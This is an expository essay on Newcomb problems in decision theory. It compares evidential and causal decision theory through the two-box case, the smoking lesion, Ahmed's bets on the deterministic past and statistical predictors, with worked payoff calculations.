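# Newcomb problems from physics: choices correlated with facts the chooser cannot observe

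## Choices that are evidence for what they do not cause

A Newcomb problem is a decision in which an act is evidence for some state of the world that it does not cause. Two rules for rational choice give different answers in such cases. Both select the act with the best expected outcome, but evidential decision theory (EDT) uses probabilities conditional on the act, while causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act can affect. In ordinary life the two rules nearly always select the same act, because an act that is evidence for a good result usually helps to produce it. Physics may supply exceptions, because the laws of nature tie a person's choice to the distant past, to the particles in her own body and perhaps to measurements made far away, none of which her choice seems to produce.

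According to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010), the physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960 to test his own ideas but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend and published it in 1969 with Newcomb's permission.

### The two boxes

A chooser has two boxes in front of her. One contains $1,000. The second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and she cannot see which. She may take both boxes or only the second. A predictor who has studied her, and whose forecasts she has every reason to trust, has already predicted her choice. He put the $1,000,000 in the second box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all of this except what he predicted.

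| | He predicted one box | He predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (Nozick 1991) restates two conflicting arguments about this choice. The first is that she should take one box, because the predictor almost certainly foresaw her choice, so she will almost certainly get the million if she takes one box and only $1,000 if she takes both. The second is that she should take both, because the million is already in the box or it is not, and in either column of the table, taking both boxes (the bottom row) pays exactly $1,000 more.

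The argument for taking both boxes relies on dominance. One act dominates another if it does better in every state of the world, provided the choice between them does not affect which state holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why this condition matters with the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His reasoning has the form of a dominance argument, but it is bad because studying changes his chance of passing, so the condition is not met.

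Whether dominance applies also depends on how one draws the table. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, relabel the columns "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, and taking both pays $1,000 or $1,001,000. Neither choice is better in both columns, so the dominance argument no longer applies, though the facts of the case are the same. A defender of taking both boxes can fairly reply that once the prediction is in place, the choice determines whether it was correct, so the new columns are not states beyond the chooser's influence, as the contents of the box are.

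Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it was, with "large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". Newcomb said he would take one box, while Nozick favoured taking both.

### What each rule computes

Both rules tell the chooser to work out a weighted average of how well each act might turn out, and to choose the act with the highest average. They differ in the weights. For EDT the value of an act A is

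V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

Here S is a possible state of the world, and exactly one of the states obtains. In Newcomb's problem the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty". The utility u(A & S) is how good it is for the chooser if she does A and S obtains, which for simplicity can be counted in dollars. P(S | A) is the probability she gives to S on the supposition that she does A, which is P(S & A) divided by P(A). Σ means that the products are summed over all the states. V measures how welcome it would be to learn that one is about to do A.

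For CDT the value of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(A → S) × u(A & S)

The only new symbol is the arrow. A → S is the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would obtain", and P(A → S) is the probability that this conditional is true. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, first published in 1978, call such a proposition a counterfactual. More generally, a counterfactual is a conditional about what would have happened if something, such as the choice, had been different. David Lewis, another founder of CDT, did not use the arrow. He averaged over complete hypotheses K about how the things the chooser cares about depend on her present acts, so that U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K). In Newcomb's problem, his formula and the one with counterfactuals give the same result.

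Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, works through the case of a predictor who is right 99% of the time. For EDT the sums are:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT favours taking one box by a huge margin. The 99% does not enter the CDT calculation, because her choice has no effect on what is in the box. The probability α that the box would be empty is the same whether she were to take one box or both.

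U(one box) = α × $0 + (1 − α) × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = α × $1,000 + (1 − α) × $1,001,000 = U(one box) + $1,000

If she thinks the box is equally likely to be empty or full, the two values are $500,000 and $501,000. If she is 99% sure that it is empty, they are $10,000 and $11,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever α is, so the calculation is another form of the dominance argument.

How good does the predictor have to be before the rules disagree? Let R be the probability that he is right, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, derives the threshold. EDT values one box above two when

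R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

Moving the terms in R to the left gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, so R must exceed 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. CDT favours both boxes at every value of R. For a small prize x and a large prize z, the same algebra gives R > 1/2 + x/(2z). If the large prize is ten times the small one, the predictor needs to be right more than 55% of the time, and this threshold falls towards one half as the large prize grows. This matters for cases from physics, where the correlation between a choice and some unobserved fact could be very weak, because a weak correlation is enough if the large prize is sufficiently bigger than the small one.

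Nozick's intuition, at least, did not follow the formula here. He presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take one. Some theorists hold that one-boxing is plainly right if the predictor is completely reliable, since the only possible results are then $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Causal decision theorists answer that a person who takes one box would still have been $1,000 richer had she taken both.

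The 99% figure has to be the predictor's accuracy given each act, which a good overall record does not guarantee. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes, and that a predictor always predicts both. He is right 99% of the time, but wrong about everyone who takes one box. Someone who knew how he worked would expect $0 from one box and $1,000 from both, so EDT, like CDT, would recommend both. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised this objection to the usual telling in 1975. Most writers since then have stipulated that the predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both.

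### How a correlation arises without direct causation

Newcomb's problem requires only that an act be correlated with a state it does not cause, with or without a mysterious predictor. The most common reason for such a correlation is a common cause, an earlier event that produces both the act and the state.

The stock example in decision theory is the smoking lesion. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, diagrams it with arrows from a genetic lesion to both smoking and cancer. In the simplest version, smoking itself is harmless. An invented population of 1,000 people, half of whom carry the lesion, illustrates how the correlation arises. Among carriers, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of the others. Whether or not they smoke, 60% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers get cancer.

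| | Smokers | Of whom get cancer | Non-smokers | Of whom get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 400 | 240 | 100 | 60 |
| Non-carriers | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Everyone | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |

Half of the smokers get cancer, compared with only a fifth of the non-smokers, although smoking harms nobody. The difference disappears when we look separately at people with the lesion and people without it. Someone who knows whether she has the lesion therefore learns nothing about her cancer risk from her smoking, and the lesion is said to "screen off" the correlation. For someone who doesn't know, smoking appears to be evidence that she will get cancer. A person who enjoys smoking and uses these percentages directly in the EDT formula will abstain if she fears cancer enough, whereas she will smoke if she follows CDT.

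Nozick used a case of this kind in 1969. In Schmidtz and Wright's retelling, Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of a heritable disease, or Tom, who did not. The disease is correlated with an inherited tendency towards academic life. Joe would rather be an academic, but he notices that he is less likely to be Stu's son if he becomes an athlete. Nozick thought it wild to choose a career for that reason, since Joe cannot change who his father was. He concluded from examples like this that probabilities conditional on an act should not override dominance when the act does not influence the state.

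Newcomb's problem has much the same structure. In Sjölander's diagram, the chooser's background and her way of making decisions influence both the prediction and the act. There is no arrow from the act to the prediction, because the prediction came earlier, or from the prediction to the act, because she does not know what was predicted. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, describe an everyday version. The chooser took a personality test two days ago, and whatever in her character shaped her answers also shapes her choice. A tester with a known record used those answers to decide whether to put $1,000 in a closed box. Beside the box lies a $50 bill. If the tester is right 60% of the time, EDT values the closed box alone at $600 and the two together at $450, while CDT always values taking both at $50 more than taking the box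 alone.

Even without a common cause, an act can be evidence for a state because the state helped to cause the act. For example, the condition of a person's brain this morning helps to cause what she does this afternoon, so her act is evidence about that condition. Several of the cases from physics follow this pattern.

### Where physics supplies the correlation

Determinism is the thesis that a complete past state and the laws of nature together entail everything that happens later. If it is true, every choice carries information about the past, because only some complete past states lead to that choice. This holds whether or not anyone could predict the future in practice. Determinism also complicates counterfactuals. If a person in a deterministic world had chosen otherwise, either the past or the laws would have been different, and applying the CDT formula requires specifying which.

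Physicists call the complete state of a system, down to every particle, its microstate. This is far more detailed than anything people can observe. A macrostate is the coarse description that people can observe. For the air in a room, the macrostate includes the temperature and pressure, while the microstate includes the position and velocity of each molecule. An enormous number of microstates fit each macrostate. Two people could therefore be alike in every way that they or an observer could detect, but differ in their microstates and choose differently. In that case the choice is evidence about a hidden factor, a physical fact that is correlated with the choice and that the chooser cannot observe beforehand.

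Physics offers four sources of such correlations. The first is deterministic law, under which a choice is evidence about the whole earlier state of the world, so a person can in effect bet on the past. The second is a predictor who measures the particles in her body, and who could calculate her choice from their microstate and so fill the boxes without supernatural foresight. The third is entangled particles, which share a single quantum state and give correlated measurement results however far apart they are, though Koberinski and colleagues deny that EDT and CDT conflict over bets on those results. The fourth is the microscopic past. Many microstates fit everything anyone has recorded about yesterday, and today's choice may be evidence about which of them was real.

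Each of these cases raises the questions of what a rational chooser does and what she must be unable to know for EDT and CDT to disagree. Even with ordinary boxes, they disagree only if she is ignorant of certain things. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates in the audience have just scoffed at someone who took one box. As Neal points out, she can work out that Cassandra expects philosophy students to take both boxes, and so that the closed box is empty. Given what she knows, taking one box is no longer evidence of a million dollars, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both.

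## The case for acting on correlations that are not causal

Evidentialists, who accept EDT, hold that a chooser should ask what her act would be evidence for, and that once she knows this, causal facts are irrelevant to her choice. Lewis, a causal decision theorist, described how Newcomb's problem looks to them in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). They reason with the indicative conditionals "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire" and "if I take both, I will not", so they see a choice between a million and a thousand. Causal decision theorists can accept those conditionals, but they think a chooser should use counterfactuals instead.

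People split about evenly over Newcomb's boxes, so an evidentialist needs a different example to persuade anyone. Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014), titled *Causal Decision Theory is false* in draft, offers one in which the correlation comes from deterministic law alone.

### Betting on the past

Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on a proposition P, which he has written on a slip of paper in his pocket. Bet 1 risks $1 to win $10. Bet 2 risks $10 to win $1.

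| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Before Suzie chooses, he tells her that P is true if the world's past state causes her to take Bet 2, and false otherwise. She believes him, and she also believes in determinism.

If Suzie takes Bet 2, the past determined her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, the past determined her to take that, so P is false and she loses $1. Nobody ever wins or loses $10. Suzie can work this out before she chooses, and a bookmaker who understood it could keep collecting $1 from people each time they took Bet 1. Yet Bet 1 dominates Bet 2, because she would win $10 rather than $1 if P is true, and lose $1 rather than $10 if P is false.

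In this rough wording, P seems to be partly about the bet itself, so a causal decision theorist could reply that Suzie makes P false by taking Bet 1. Ahmed therefore made P more precise. Suzie now takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is now the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers her hand. That is, she lowers her hand in every possible world with that state and those laws. When we ask whether P would still have been true if she had acted differently, we apply the laws of the real world, even if something in the imagined world breaks them. Whether P is true therefore depends only on the state of the world on that day, which on the usual view Suzie cannot influence by moving her hand.

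Let p be the probability that Suzie gives to P. For CDT the two bets are worth:

U(Bet 1) = 10 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = 1 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead whatever p is. The same p appears in both lines because of how most causal decision theorists read counterfactuals. On Lewis's account, if Suzie had moved her hand the other way, history would have run as it did until shortly before the movement. Then a "small miracle", a minor breach of the actual laws such as the firing of one extra neuron, would have led to the different movement. The state of the world in 10 million BC would have been the same, so P would have had the same truth value.

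EDT uses the probability of P given each bet, which is 0 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2:

V(Bet 1) = 0 × $10 − 1 × $1 = −$1

V(Bet 2) = 1 × $1 − 0 × $10 = $1

Ahmed thinks it so obvious that Suzie should take Bet 2 that it is hard to argue for, but he offers another way to see it. Suppose she is going to lower her hand, so that P is true. Under CDT, the $10 she would have won by raising it is a reason to raise it, but she would have won only in a world where a neuron broke the laws of nature. Suppose instead that she is going to raise her hand. Under CDT, the $10 she would have lost by lowering it is a reason not to lower it, but that loss would also have required a miracle. Both $10 entries in the table belong to worlds where the actual laws fail, and both $1 entries to worlds where they hold. Bet 1 is therefore in effect a ten-to-one bet that the laws of nature will have broken down within the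 next few minutes, which Suzie is certain will not happen.

Ahmed explains the error with a tennis example. A gambler is about to bet on the next match between Nadal and Federer, which will be on clay. An oracle tells her that Federer will win 95% of their future matches, and that Nadal will win all of those on clay. She should back Nadal, because the second fact is about the kind of match she is betting on. Ahmed compares CDT to a gambler who backs Federer. CDT recommends Bet 1 because it does better across a range of merely possible worlds, even though Suzie already knows that Bet 2 does better in the actual world.

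### A determined choice that is still a choice

The argument assumes that the past determines what Suzie does and that she still chooses freely. Ahmed, like Lewis, calls this combination soft determinism. He does not try to define freedom. He needs only the claim that if Suzie is free to take either bet, there is some point in her deliberating between them, and a theory of rational choice ought to identify the rational one.

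Someone who thinks that determinism rules out freedom can reject the assumption and say that CDT need not cover Suzie's choice. Ahmed objects that any evidence for determinism would then be evidence that CDT does not apply to human beings. People want a decision theory for the decisions they actually face, even if a philosopher would not count those decisions as free, and we can apply EDT to Suzie's choice without first knowing whether determinism is true.

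A subtler objection grants her freedom but disputes the table. Suzie is certain of determinism, so she is certain that she will not win $10 and will not lose $10. Those outcomes are not open to her, and an honest table would leave them out:

| | What happens if determinism is true |
|---|---|
| Bet 1 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 |

With only these outcomes to consider, CDT recommends Bet 2 as well, and the counterexample disappears.

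Ahmed replies that a causal decision theorist cannot exclude the other two outcomes. Until Suzie decides, she gives P a positive probability. Under CDT, P does not depend on her bet, so she must give the same probability to the counterfactual "if I were to take Bet 1, P would be true". That probability is the weight on the $10 win in the formula for U(Bet 1). Anyone who sets it to zero because Bet 1 and P will certainly not occur together is using the probability of P given the bet, as an evidentialist would. The reply works against Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT and against Lewis's. It leaves open whether a new theory could exclude the impossible outcomes in this case and still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

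Solomon, in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, finds a further difficulty for CDT. If the laws and the past rule out a combination of act and state, we cannot sensibly say how good it would be for the chooser, because it describes no possible situation. Yet the reasoning that supports taking both boxes gives such combinations positive weight, so the sum CDT uses to evaluate an act would include a term with no defined value.

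James Joyce, a prominent defender of CDT, denies that a determined chooser has a real choice. *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* (Kment, 2023) reports and criticises his argument, which concerns a chooser who is highly confident of determinism but not certain. If determinism is true, only one act is compatible with the past and the laws, so she has nothing to decide. She should therefore deliberate on the assumption that it is false, and on that assumption Bet 1 is better. Kment doubts that determinism would leave her nothing to decide, since the past might determine a person's act by determining that she makes a genuine decision to perform it. He also describes a case in which Joyce's advice looks bad. A chooser who is almost sure of determinism can bet on it, winning $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, or bet against it, losing $1,000,000 if it is true and winning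 $1 if it is false. If she ignores the possibility that she is determined, she will bet against determinism to win the $1.

### A case without a predictor

Newcomb's story involves someone with astonishing foresight, so a defender of CDT may dismiss whatever follows from it. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, said that only a "space cadet" would seriously believe he was in such a situation. Ahmed's case avoids this objection because Suzie needs only to believe in determinism and in her own freedom, as many sensible people do. The case also needs no laboratory, unlike the bets on entangled particles in Ahmed and Caulton (2014).

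Settling the bet is a problem, because nobody has a record of every particle in 10 million BC. Billy could infer whether P was true by watching Suzie's hand, but Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (2021) that this would ruin the example. Her winnings would then depend on her hand, which she controls, so under CDT she should lower it. If Billy instead calculated the answer from the ancient state, he would need the powers of an ideal predictor, and the story would be as far-fetched as Newcomb's.

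Ahmed's solution, as Schwarz reports it, is to drop the payments and suppose that the chooser cares about the ancient state for its own sake. In Schwarz's version, she strongly wants the world of 10,000 years ago to have been in a state that leads to her lowering her hand, and she also mildly enjoys raising it. This removes the bookmaker but gives her a very peculiar desire. The peculiarity is no objection in principle, because both decision theories take a person's desires as given, but it makes intuitions about the case less trustworthy, since nobody has practice wanting such things.

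### Why ain't you rich?

The complaint that people who take Bet 1 always lose is an instance of a more general argument, which Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call the best-known argument for EDT. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box do better on average than people who take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a hundred people who take one box can expect to collect $99 million between them, while a hundred who take both can expect $1.1 million. Everyone can see this in advance, including causal decision theorists. The argument is that CDT gives bad advice, because it commits its followers to an option that they can foresee will do worse.

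Lewis replied that the people who took both boxes never had the chance to be rich. By the time they chose, there was no million in the box, so they could only take $1,000 or leave it, and they took it. The people who took one box found a million there, and would have found it even if they had taken both. Gibbard and Harper had concluded that a good enough predictor can make sure that irrational people get rich. Lewis preferred to say that irrationality is "pre-rewarded", because he did not want to suggest that the irrational choice causes the payout.

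He then asked whether an evidentialist has to accept that moral, at least as a general possibility, and concluded that she does not. Suppose the predictor now leaves the million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT condemns, and tells them so. If evidentialists could agree that irrationality may be rewarded in advance, this story should be coherent.

A predictor who leaves the million only for choices that EDT counts as irrational is a contradictory case. Let m₁ be the chooser's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and m₂ her probability that it is there if she takes both. Because $1,000 is a thousandth of the million, EDT favours one box when m₁ is greater than m₂ + 0.001, and both boxes when it is less. Suppose that EDT counts taking one box as irrational. Then the predictor rewards those who take one box, so m₁ is close to 1 and m₂ close to 0, and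 EDT recommends taking one box. A parallel contradiction follows if EDT counts taking both as irrational. If EDT ranks the two choices equally, the predictor never leaves the million, so m₁ and m₂ are both close to 0 and the sure $1,000 makes taking both better. An evidentialist can therefore never agree that someone who knew what to expect was richly pre-rewarded for irrationality, because an announced reward for a choice makes that choice rational by her standard. Lewis admitted, with regret, that the result was "a standoff", in which evidentialists can consistently go on thinking that the riches prove a good deal and causal decision theorists that they prove nothing.

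In his post *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz argues that the disagreement is about who should be compared with whom. Everyone who flies first class is rich, he notes, but nobody should buy a first-class ticket to become rich. Comparing what people ended up with is useful only if they faced the same choice. Ahmed counts two people as facing the same choice if they had the same information when they chose, and by that standard people who take one box do better. Schwarz also requires everything outside their control to have been the same, including what was in the boxes, and by that standard people who take both boxes always come out $1,000 ahead. He concedes that he cannot justify his standard without assuming what he wants to prove, and says that Ahmed cannot either.

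In a case due to Frank Arntzenius, the taunt seems to apply to EDT instead. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the gambler whether she is going to win it. Whichever he says, EDT advises her to bet on the Red Sox, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. If she follows EDT, she will bet on the Red Sox every time and lose an average of 70 cents a game. A follower of CDT ignores the announcement, always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

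Ahmed and Price reject the parallel with Newcomb's problem. As Schwarz explains Ahmed's answer, a gambler should consider the return she can foresee from the information she has when she bets. Once the predictor has told her that she will win, a bet on the Red Sox foreseeably pays more. Schwarz objects that anyone who judges foreseeable returns this way is already calculating them as EDT does. I think he is right that, by itself, the long-run argument explains why evidentialists find their view attractive but gives a convinced opponent no independent reason to change their mind.

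Ahmed has since attacked Lewis's reply from another direction. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* examines the claim that people who took both boxes had no opportunity to get more than $1,000. It compares their situation with a type of story, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a person acts for her own reasons while someone stands ready to force the same act on her if she wavers. Frankfurt's followers say that she could not have done otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees with them cannot also defend people who took both boxes by saying they had no opportunity to get more.

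### Whether certainty makes the difference

Lewis's reply fits Suzie's case too. If she raises her hand, P was false all along, so she could only lose $1 or $10, and she chose the smaller loss. A person who lowers her hand wins $1 when she would have won $10 by raising it. Ahmed accepts that the two problems are alike in structure, but claims that his example is better, partly because of how people respond to it. Many thoughtful people would take both boxes even if the predictor were certain to be right. But everyone he tried the bets on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including causal decision theorists, who insisted that CDT must somehow agree.

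Schwarz suspects that the wording produces some of this agreement. A bet that everything is just as it actually is sounds impossible to lose. But if you had bet against it, your bet would have been different from how it actually is, so by that reckoning you would have won. The phrase "the actual laws" in P can similarly lead readers to shift between two readings. When Schwarz instead names a particular system of laws and lets the chooser care directly about the ancient state, the case looks to him like Newcomb's problem, with the past in the role of the prediction. He has a weak intuition that she should raise her hand.

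*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) describes a choice with the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem and pairs it with a bet on the laws of nature. The chooser greatly wants the state of the world at the start of 1900 to have been one that leads, under a certain deterministic theory, to her raising her hand now, but she would slightly prefer not to raise it. The payoffs match Newcomb's if the first desire is worth a million to her and the second a thousand. The dominance argument for taking both boxes then implies that she should keep her hand down, and Elga thinks that people who accept the argument for the boxes are under pressure to accept it here.

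Certainty might still set Suzie's case apart, because she knows that Bet 1 will lose, while someone who takes both boxes usually has a small chance of $1,001,000. Ahmed cannot rely much on this difference, because in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* he argues that it is irrational to treat a predictor who is certainly right differently from one who is merely very reliable, and that a known cognitive illusion tempts people to do so. Kment agrees with Ahmed about Suzie but thinks that certainty can matter if it is certainty that the past and the laws determine the act. A predictor may be sure to be right about what a person will do even though the laws would have allowed her to prove him wrong, whereas the laws allow nobody to raise her hand when P is true.

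Suzie can prefer Bet 2 on evidential grounds without being certain of determinism. If she raises her hand, P is false whether or not determinism is true, so Bet 1 is sure to lose $1. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if the past determined her to do so and loses $10 if it did not. If d is her confidence that it did, Bet 2 has an expected value of 11d − 10 dollars, which is more than Bet 1's −$1 when d is above 9/11, or about 82%.

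Ahmed also gives a version without determinism. Let Q be a proposition about the distant past, and suppose the laws make Q 20% likely if she takes the first of two bets and 80% likely if she takes the second. The first bet wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. CDT prefers the first bet because it pays $2 more whether or not Q is true. Evidential decision theory prefers the second because it gains 20 cents on average (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3), while the first loses 20 cents (0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1). The theories would conflict in the same way if the $3 stakes were any amount between $1 and $4. However, the first bet is not a sure loss, which is what made Bet 1 look so foolish. One in five people who take it win $3, and a causal decision theorist can explain the other four's losses as Lewis explained the empty box.

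## The case for weighing only what a choice can affect

Lewis defended people who take both boxes by pointing to what was open to them when they chose. His defence rests on the view that a person deliberates to make a difference to how things turn out, so she should compare her options by the differences they would make. A fact that will be the same whatever she does gives her no reason to prefer one option to another, even if she could learn something about it from her choice.

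### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Lewis's 1981 version of CDT turns this view into a calculation. Each K in his formula is what he called a dependency hypothesis, which describes how the things the chooser cares about depend on her acts. Exactly one of these hypotheses is true, and nothing she does now affects which. Newcomb's problem has two, one for a full box and one for an empty box.

An evidentialist can work from the same list. The two theories differ only in the credence, or degree of confidence, by which they weight each hypothesis. EDT uses P(K | A), the chooser's credence in K conditional on the act, while CDT uses P(K), her unconditional credence. Lewis, as Neal quotes him, called it "essential" to use the unconditional credences. Suppose the chooser thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. If she supposes that she will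 take one box, her confidence that it is full rises to 99%. Lewis can agree that it should rise, but he denies that this gives her a reason to take one box, because her choice doesn't affect whether the money is there.

Armendt counts four early versions of CDT, by Gibbard and Harper, Brian Skyrms, Lewis, and Jordan Howard Sobel, and finds them "in spirit very much alike". They differ in details, however. If a dependency hypothesis settles only the chances of outcomes, Lewis calculates an act's value under that hypothesis with ordinary conditional probabilities. Listwa (2018), in *The faulty signal problem*, objects that this retains the evidentialist's picture of a chooser as someone who produces evidence. He prefers Sobel's method, imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world to the most similar worlds in which the chooser performs the act.

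### Medical cases

Stern calls the smoking lesion case "Big Tobacco's Dream", because the tobacco industry once hoped that the world was like that. In the invented population described earlier, 50% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers got cancer, and 35% of people did overall. Let smoking be worth 1 unit of pleasure and cancer cost 100. An evidentialist who applies these percentages directly gets

V(smoke) = 1 − 50 = −49

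V(abstain) = −20

and abstains. For CDT the risk is 35% on both lines, so smoking comes to −34 and abstaining to −35. The causal answer looks right because of what abstaining would achieve. Smoking changes nobody's risk, so with or without the lesion she would give up a pleasure and prevent nothing. Causal decision theorists call this "managing the news": the abstainer arranges to receive a good sign and leaves her health exactly as it was.

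In a case from Pruss (2010), choosing the act that would be the best news does harm. Evolution has given people with some disease a desire for the one thing that can cure it, such as unripe pears, so wanting the pears is a sign of the disease. In an illustration with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 people have the disease, and the pears cure half of the sufferers who eat them.

| | Eat the pears | Of whom stay ill | Do not eat them | Of whom stay ill |
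|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 90 | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| Do not have it | 90 | 0 | 810 | 0 |
| Everyone | 180 | 45 (25%) | 820 | 10 (1.2%) |

Someone who consults only the bottom row will avoid the pears. Lewis's method starts instead from three dependency hypotheses. There is a 5% chance that she will stay ill whatever she does, a 5% chance that she will stay ill unless she eats the pears, and a 90% chance that she is well either way. Eating them therefore lowers her risk from 10% to 5%. Pruss calls it "perverse" to refuse the only cure for a disease in order to avoid it. He adds that adaptations of this sort, unlike a real Newcomb problem, would be unsurprising, so a decision theory should get the medical cases right.

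Eating the pears brings the news that she may well be ill and that the pears may be able to help her. In *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, Gallow distinguishes news that the world is good or bad from news that an act can improve it. Orthodox CDT disregards both kinds, but Gallow thinks it should disregard only the first.

Evidentialists answer the medical cases by saying that a person who notices her own craving already has the bad news before she acts. But nobody notices a craving for one box or two, so causal decision theorists still have to show that the reasoning that seems right for smoking and pears is also right for Newcomb's boxes.

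### Whether anyone could really face Newcomb's problem

Several philosophers have doubted that intuitions about the boxes are worth much, because they doubted such a situation could exist. Neal, a statistician, collects their statements. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits everything the story naturally suggests. Ahmed wrote in 2014 that even a version with a 90% accurate predictor is science fiction that no real person will ever face. José Luis Bermúdez in 2018 challenged anyone who uses the problem against EDT to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could arrive at the conditional probabilities it requires.

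Neal takes up that challenge in a paper of August 2026, which sets conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. The choosers are people from a population in which some would take one box and some both, and at least some of them think carefully. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. He may examine a chooser and look into her history, but he fills the boxes before she begins to deliberate, because earlier deliberation might influence the prediction. She then has plenty of time to decide. She plays once, cares only about the money, and knows how the game works and how accurate the predictor is. The predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both.

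The most demanding condition concerns the chooser's own point of view. Let B be everything she knows, including how her deliberation has gone so far, and let R be the predictor's accuracy. Then

P(he is right | she takes one box & B) = P(he is right | she takes both & B) = R

The chooser must know nothing about herself that gives her reason to think she is easier or harder to predict than other people. Using a random device to choose can break this condition. Suppose half the choosers use a device that selects one box 80% of the time, the other half use a device that selects one box 20% of the time, and the predictor can tell which device each person will use. He is right about 80% of the people who take one box and 80% of those who take both. But a chooser who has settled on the first device can work out, before it selects anything, that the million is there.

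### A predictor who uses ordinary statistics

Neal's predictor sorts people into categories, for example by whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimetres tall and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four criteria give sixteen combinations. Groups of people differ on average in nearly everything, so it would be a strange coincidence if they all responded to Newcomb's problem in the same way on average.

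In his simplest example there are only two groups. Scaled to 1,000 people, it looks like this:

| | Would take one box | Would take both | Predictor expects one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (800 people) | 40 | 760 | for 13.9% of the group, at random |
| Group 2 (200 people) | 110 | 90 | for everyone |

If the predictor guessed the majority choice in each group, he would predict correctly for 73% of the people who take one box and 89% of those who take both. The random predictions in Group 1 bring both rates to 77%, or roughly 116 of the 150 people who take one box and 654 of the 850 who take both. A second example, with three groups, reaches 70.7% accuracy. Both figures are far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT begin to disagree.

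To learn how each group behaves, the predictor has to deceive early subjects. People may answer a hypothetical question differently from how they would act with real money, so he must convince these subjects that the game is real and that he already has a good record, perhaps by bribing false witnesses. If he can't reach the accuracy he claimed, he claims less and starts again with new people. Once his claim matches the accuracy the data allow, he can tell later choosers the truth. The process could conceivably never settle above 50%, though Neal thinks this is unlikely.

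A real experiment provides a little evidence. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program, which did not actually exist, had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the session. When they later examined those answers, they found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the people who took one box and 71% of those who took both. Neal points out that these figures overstate how accurate the rule would be for new people, because the researchers picked it using the same 40 responses they tested it on.

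### How much the chooser may know

Categories create the difficulty that Cassandra's philosophy student ran into, because a member of Group 2 who knew the predictor's method could work out that the million was there. But if she does not know her group, she can know all the other numbers in the table and still face a Newcomb problem. Taking one box makes it more likely that she belongs to Group 2, and working through the probabilities gives her exactly 77%.

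Neal also calculates what a rational person should believe in intermediate cases. He supposes a predictor who is right 70% of the time and a chooser who starts with no idea how often people in each group take one box. With two groups, her probability that the predictor is right about her is as follows, whichever choice she makes.

| What she knows | Probability that he is right about her |
|---|---|
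| Not which group she is in | 70% |
| Her group, which is half the population | 70% |
| Her group, which is 80% of the population | 71.7% |
| Her group, which is 20% of the population | 63.1% |
| Her group, which is half the population, and that she has a trait, unused by the predictor, that 20% of people share | 56.2% |

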